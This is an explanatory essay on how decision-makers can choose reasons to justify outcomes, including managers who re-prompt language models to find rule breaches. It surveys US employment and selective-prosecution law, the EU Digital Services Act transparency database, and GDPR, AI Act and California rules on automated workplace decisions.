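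Writing style can reveal a person's background even when their name is hidden. Priest rewrote every complaint in one plain style. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social standing gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. In a small firm, Dana's remark about the third rota change would still identify her team, if not her.

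At the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid, an employer can afford to judge everyone, but doing so means reading everyone's messages. A random sample intrudes less and can still show roughly how common a breach is. If the employer checks 50 randomly chosen colleagues for the breach Dana is charged with and finds it in 40 of them, her breach does little to explain why the employer chose her. No trial seems to have measured whether such sampling makes employers punish more evenly.

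**Logs** would have helped in the Krafton and Autofit disputes, where the ChatGPT conversations were missing and the judges had to infer what people had asked. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", which records each change to a prompt and the reason for it, along with inputs and outputs, much as programmers track changes to software. They have not tested it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers report every combination of model and prompt they tried. With 18 models and a handful of rewordings, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false finding for 94.4% of the untrue hypotheses.

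An auditor can partly check a log by rerunning the cases in it. Suppose a logged verdict of "breach" comes back in only two of 20 fresh runs. One such case proves little, because an honest user sometimes gets an unlikely answer. If 30 of 50 logged verdicts are that rare when rerun, the manager has probably been discarding runs.

**Narrowing the code** should in theory limit chosen reasons, because 20 independent rules catch far fewer people than 200, but no experiment seems to have shortened a code and counted how often people could still get the result they wanted. In the Spotify tests, wordiness hurt accuracy and added substance improved it, so employers should cut overlapping rules and catch-all clauses before they cut definitions or exceptions. Employers could use the test with opposite rationales to find the clauses to cut first.

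**A human reviewer** can protect people only with the power to refuse. Michael McDonald objected in writing to the cancellation of harmless humanities grants, and DOGE cancelled them anyway. The evidence that human checks help is indirect. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels alone gave false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The precedent system at Xiaohongshu sends a post to a person when no stored case qualifies to be counted in the vote, but the paper on the system does not examine what that person decides.

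Because a model's argument can change people's minds, the reviewer should read the facts and the rule and write down a verdict before seeing the model's rationale. The employer can then secretly add a few cases with invented breaches and count how many the reviewer rejects.

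## What the law requires of a stated reason

Few employers will volunteer for an audit that could show they chose their reasons to fit the result, and Dana cannot order one. The law that applies to her determines whether she gets more than a well-written paragraph about section 4.2. Laws on employment, policing and online platforms all deal with stated reasons, but many entitle people to a reason without the data needed to compare their case with similar ones.

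### Three steps in an American employment case

Most workers who sue for discrimination have no written admission from the employer. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a way to prove discrimination indirectly. The company said it had not rehired Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, because he had joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant.

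LexBlog's *McDonnell Douglas and the Convincing Mosaic* (2025) sets out the steps, which courts also use for claims of retaliation:

1. The worker makes an initial case. For discrimination, this means showing that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and suffered some harm at work in circumstances that suggest bias.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.
3. The worker shows that the reason is a pretext.

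The employer has the easiest task, which is to "articulate" a reason, in the words of Norton Rose Fulbright's *SCOTUS rejects heightened burden for reverse discrimination claims*. It needs some evidence for the reason but does not have to persuade the court that the reason is true. The worker normally gets the data for a comparison through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can make the other hand over documents.

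Green had joined the protest, so he could not win by showing that the company had invented his involvement. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts against it were of comparable seriousness. A worker who broke a rule can therefore still prove pretext if she can find employees of another race who did something comparably serious and were treated better.

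A worker can also show that the employer's stated reason is false. Roger Reeves's employer said it fired him over errors in attendance records, but he said the real reason was his age. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury may, but need not, infer discrimination from a false explanation, partly because the employer is in the best position to give the real one. Fuller (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Adopts “Pretext Only” Approach*, explains that the ruling rejected a stricter "pretext plus" standard, which required a worker who had disproved the employer's reason to provide further evidence of discrimination.

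### Dana's dismissal in court

Suppose Dana works in a US state that lets her sue over retaliation for calling the safety inspectorate, and the court uses the three steps. She called on 3 March, and the company dismissed her on 10 March for breaching section 4.2. The one-week gap is probably enough to satisfy the first step.

At the second step, the company produces the code, her message and the model's rationale. All three are genuine, but a code with 200 rules would almost always contain a rule the company could cite. The rationale may also help the company at the third step, because many courts ask whether an employer honestly believed its reason, not whether the reason was correct. The manager can testify that he consulted an impartial system and trusted its answer. Some courts also require the belief to rest on a reasonable inquiry, and asking a chatbot a leading question is a poor way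 to inquire.

Dana can still win with evidence of the following kinds.

| Evidence | What Dana would try to show | The company's likely answer | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparators | Colleagues wrote similar messages and kept their jobs | Their messages were milder, or they had cleaner records | The company |
| Shifting explanations | The letter cites her tone, but a witness cites posting out of hours | Both were reasons from the start | Dana has the letter |
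| Timing | Nobody searched her messages before she made the call | A colleague happened to complain that week | The company, apart from the date of the call |
| Prompts | The model cleared her until the manager changed the question | The original question was badly worded | The company, or the manager's private account |

Courts disagree about how similar a comparator has to be. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, requires the comparator and the plaintiff to be alike "in all material respects". This ordinarily means that they engaged in the same basic conduct under the same policy, usually with the same supervisor and a similar disciplinary record.

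A long code lets the employer reduce the number of comparators by adding charges. In the earlier example, each of the firm's 1,000 employees has an independent 2% chance of breaking each rule. If the company dismisses Dana for breaking one rule, about 20 colleagues will have broken it too. If it cites two rules, the expected number who broke both is 0.4, so she may have no comparator. She can reply that the second charge is trivial and that colleagues who broke only the first rule are similar enough, but she must then persuade the court of that similarity before it considers the comparison.

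A model can also help the company avoid changing its explanation, which hurt both Krafton and Autofit. If the dismissal letter lists every breach the model can find, the company can emphasize a different one at trial without adding a new reason. But Dana could ask why the company had never cared about most of those breaches.

The Supreme Court has said that when timing is the only evidence of a causal link, the two events must be "very close" in time, and it has cited decisions that found gaps of three and four months too long. A manager who starts searching Dana's messages the day after her call but dismisses her in July may therefore look less suspicious than one who dismisses her within a week. The date of the first prompt would be better evidence than the date of the dismissal, if there is a record of it.

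The three-step test also faces criticism. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* describes the Eleventh Circuit's alternative, a "convincing mosaic" of evidence such as suspicious timing, shifting justifications and patterns of bias. This would help Dana if she had several suggestive facts but no close comparator. The Supreme Court decided *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) summarizes the decision as barring courts from setting a higher standard of evidence for members of majority groups. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch used the case to call for an end to the three-step test.

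According to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*, the Fourth and Tenth Circuits have since cited the two justices when relaxing the requirement to prove pretext. But on 12 January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear another challenge to the test, and Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports that federal courts remain divided. A looser test would let more workers reach a jury, but it would not by itself give them more records.

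### Prosecutions and arrests

A criminal defendant who alleges selective prosecution may need to find similarly situated people who were not prosecuted before he can see the files that would identify them. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles said that federal prosecutors had picked them because of their race. To support their request for the government's records, they offered a list from the public defender's office showing that the defendant was Black in all 24 of the relevant drug cases the office had closed in 1991.

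The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Courts presume that prosecutors act lawfully, so a defendant has to prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. Even to obtain the records, he needs some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not. The list contained only people whom prosecutors had charged, so it could not supply that evidence. The Court suggested looking for defendants of other races whom California had prosecuted and federal officers had known about, but whom federal prosecutors had not charged.

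That search was at least possible, because criminal cases leave public records. An office that used a model to search for charges would have better evidence in its prompts and its list of people searched, but a defendant would probably have to meet the *Armstrong* test before seeing either. The rule protects prosecutors from expensive and speculative requests. It also protects a prosecutor who picked the person first and then looked for a charge, as long as the people he chose not to prosecute are hard to find.

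Under *Nieves v. Bartlett*, a person who sues police for an arrest in retaliation for speech normally loses if the police had probable cause. This leaves many people unprotected if Gorsuch is right that almost anyone can be arrested for something. The exception, which the jaywalking critic could use, requires objective evidence that police did not arrest similar people who had not engaged in the same sort of speech.

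In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court made that exception easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a new councillor in Castle Hills, Texas, had helped organize a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting, the petition turned up in her binder. She said she had not put it there intentionally, though Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurrence that surveillance video shows her taking it from the mayor's papers. The city's investigator obtained a warrant for her arrest under a law against removing government records. She spent an evening in jail before the district attorney dropped the charges.

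Gonzalez accepted that there was probable cause. To show that her arrest was unusual, she reviewed ten years of charges in the county and found 215 felony indictments under the same law, typically for using or making fake identity documents. None was for trying to steal a non-binding document such as a petition. An appeals court had rejected this evidence because she could not name anyone who had mishandled a petition in the same way and escaped arrest. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that a demand for "virtually identical and identifiable comparators goes too far". It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether her survey was enough.

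How much such a survey proves depends on how common the conduct is. If police arrest someone in half of the incidents they learn about, and decide each case independently, the chance of no arrests in k incidents is 0.5^k. That chance is 50% if there was one incident in ten years, so an empty record would be very weak evidence, but it is about 0.1% if there were ten. People probably don't take petitions from council tables very often, which weakens Gonzalez's evidence. The same kind of evidence would be much stronger in a case about a broad conduct rule. If staff send curt messages every day and the company has never dismissed anybody for one, Dana hardly needs to name a comparator.

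Under *Gonzalez*, a plaintiff can therefore use a record of past enforcement instead of a list of people who went unpunished for the same conduct. But the plaintiff still has to obtain that record. Gonzalez could search county charges, while Dana would need her employer's disciplinary files.

### What a platform owes its users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a right to reasons without having to sue. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and generally since 17 February 2024. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 14(4) requires providers to apply their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' rights, including freedom of expression.

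Article 14(4) does not expressly require platforms to treat like cases alike. A platform that removed one side's insults and left the other's up would have trouble calling that objective, but the article gives users no access to the cases they would need to prove the unequal treatment.

Article 17 covers the individual decision. When a platform removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account, it normally has to send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include:

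- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- any use of automated means, including whether they detected the content;
- the law or term that the content broke, with an explanation of why it did;
- the user's options for challenging the decision.

This is more than Fox's termination letters gave the humanities grantees. It would also let a user check whether the platform had misread the post. But a platform can get a specific explanation from a model for either verdict, so the duty to explain protects less against selective justification than against silence. The duty to disclose automation doesn't cover the prompt, the model version or any discarded runs, so a user who learns that a machine made the decision still can't repeat it.

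Users can complain to an online platform for free for at least six months. Article 20 requires the platform to handle complaints in a "non-discriminatory" and "non-arbitrary" way, and qualified staff must supervise the result. A user can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which cannot impose a binding settlement. Small platforms are generally exempt from both procedures. These procedures give a person a chance to notice that a reason doesn't fit, but a user who alleges unequal treatment still has to find the posts that were treated differently.

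### Billions of reasons, without the posts

Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send their statements, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. It listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

Despite its size, the database is poorly suited to finding comparators, because it covers only content that platforms restricted and doesn't include the posts themselves. A researcher can count how often a platform cites a rule but cannot tell whether two removed posts were alike, or how many others broke the same rule without being restricted. The 24 cases in *Armstrong* likewise included no similar offenders who had not been prosecuted.

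The reasons are often vague as well. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms and 0.2% on illegality. Facebook cited a violation of "sections 3.2" of its terms for every decision based on those terms. In the field for facts and circumstances, Google Shopping used one standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok wrote only that it had acted on its own initiative in 98.5% of its statements.

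Some of these platforms were more specific elsewhere in the same statements. Google Shopping's grounds included "promotional overlay on image", from which a seller can tell what to fix. Facebook's ground, by contrast, never changes because it is broad enough to fit whatever Facebook removes, and a user can hardly argue that it fits one post less well than another.

A small recent sample suggests that the problem has continued. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them, and then checked the grades himself. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One listed five possible reasons, and its keyword field suggested that the content was not in German, although the statement recorded its language as German. Another had the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for facts. Nearly all the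 statements came from a single day, and the versions users received may have included more information, so the sample cannot show how common these faults are.

Platforms also have to put each decision into one of 17 categories, and the categories overlap. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out that the catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which other categories also cover. A platform that removes a prohibited product can therefore choose between two true labels. A long code gives an employer a similar choice, although here the regulator wrote the list.

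Ranucci and colleagues argue that the overlap may explain some of the vague reporting, which is plausible. However, they cite 99.8% as the share of statements in the catch-all category, while in Kaushal and colleagues' study it is the share based on a platform's terms instead of the law. These are separate fields, so a decision based on a platform's terms can still have a specific category such as violence.

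The disclosures about automation are unreliable too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with eight social media platforms' summary reports for the same period. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked almost all its statements as involving no automation, though it acted on nearly all the content on the day it was posted.

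The totals conflict as well. X reported taking about 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, but none of them appear in the database. For user content on YouTube, the report listed about 30 million actions and the database about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is right, and some platforms may count actions differently in each. Still, a user who is told that a person reviewed her post has reason to doubt it.

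A 2025 study, *Trading nuance for scale*, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of 439 million decisions automatically and uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. "Uniformly" here means in every country, so a platform could still remove one post everywhere and leave an identical post up. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3.52 billion statements, concluded that the database lacks key data for scrutinizing decisions. The DSA also lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms, which could supply the missing posts, but Ranucci and colleagues write that such access has not proved reliable.

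### Automated decisions about workers

The DSA does not cover Dana's dismissal. Several newer rules, and one older one, deal with automated decisions at work.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Does the worker get data about colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 25 May 2018 | Limits on solely automated decisions, usually with a right to human review and to contest the result | No |
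| EU AI Act, high-risk employment systems | From 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted, but the Commission has proposed a delay | Human oversight, notice to workers, logs and an explanation of certain decisions | No, though the employer keeps logs |
| California privacy rules | In force since 1 January 2026, with employers' duties on automated decisions starting on 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to an explanation and, in some cases, a right to opt out | No |
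| California anti-discrimination rules | Since 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated systems, and four years of record-keeping | Not directly, but the employer has to keep data that a lawsuit could reach |

GDPR Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may therefore not cover a dismissal if a manager reads the model's rationale and signs the letter. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A manager who always follows the model would be in a similar position to that lender, so the article might still apply.

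The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said it could be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For Dana, this could mean learning whether the model would have cleared her without the line from HR, which would be a version of the causal test. She could also request the personal data that the employer holds about her, but not her colleagues' disciplinary records.

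The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. A misconduct checker sold to employers fits this description better than a general chatbot that a manager opens for one case. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of "the role of the AI system" (quoted in Brandes) and the main elements of the decision. Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Regulators could use these logs to compare workers, but the Act does not entitle Dana to see the logs.

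In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk employment systems until as late as 2 December 2027. An employer should check whether the delay has become law before relying on the original date or the proposed one.

California's privacy rules cover decisions such as demotion, suspension and termination, according to HR Dive. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds. Leighton Henderson, an employment lawyer whom HR Dive interviewed, advises employers to leave the final conclusion to a human investigator because a model cannot judge a witness's credibility. The advice is sensible, but an employer that follows it may also escape the privacy rules. Dana could then have a human decision-maker but no right to an explanation of what the model contributed.

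The state's anti-discrimination rules are harder to avoid this way, because they also cover systems that only help a person decide. They require employers to keep the system's inputs and results for four years. If the company had judged all its staff with one prompt, a worker who sued over race or sex discrimination could ask for the results and look for colleagues who were found in breach but kept their jobs. The rules protect characteristics such as race and sex, so Dana would need another law to protect her call to the inspectorate. And if the manager submitted only her messages, even complete records would contain no results for other staff.
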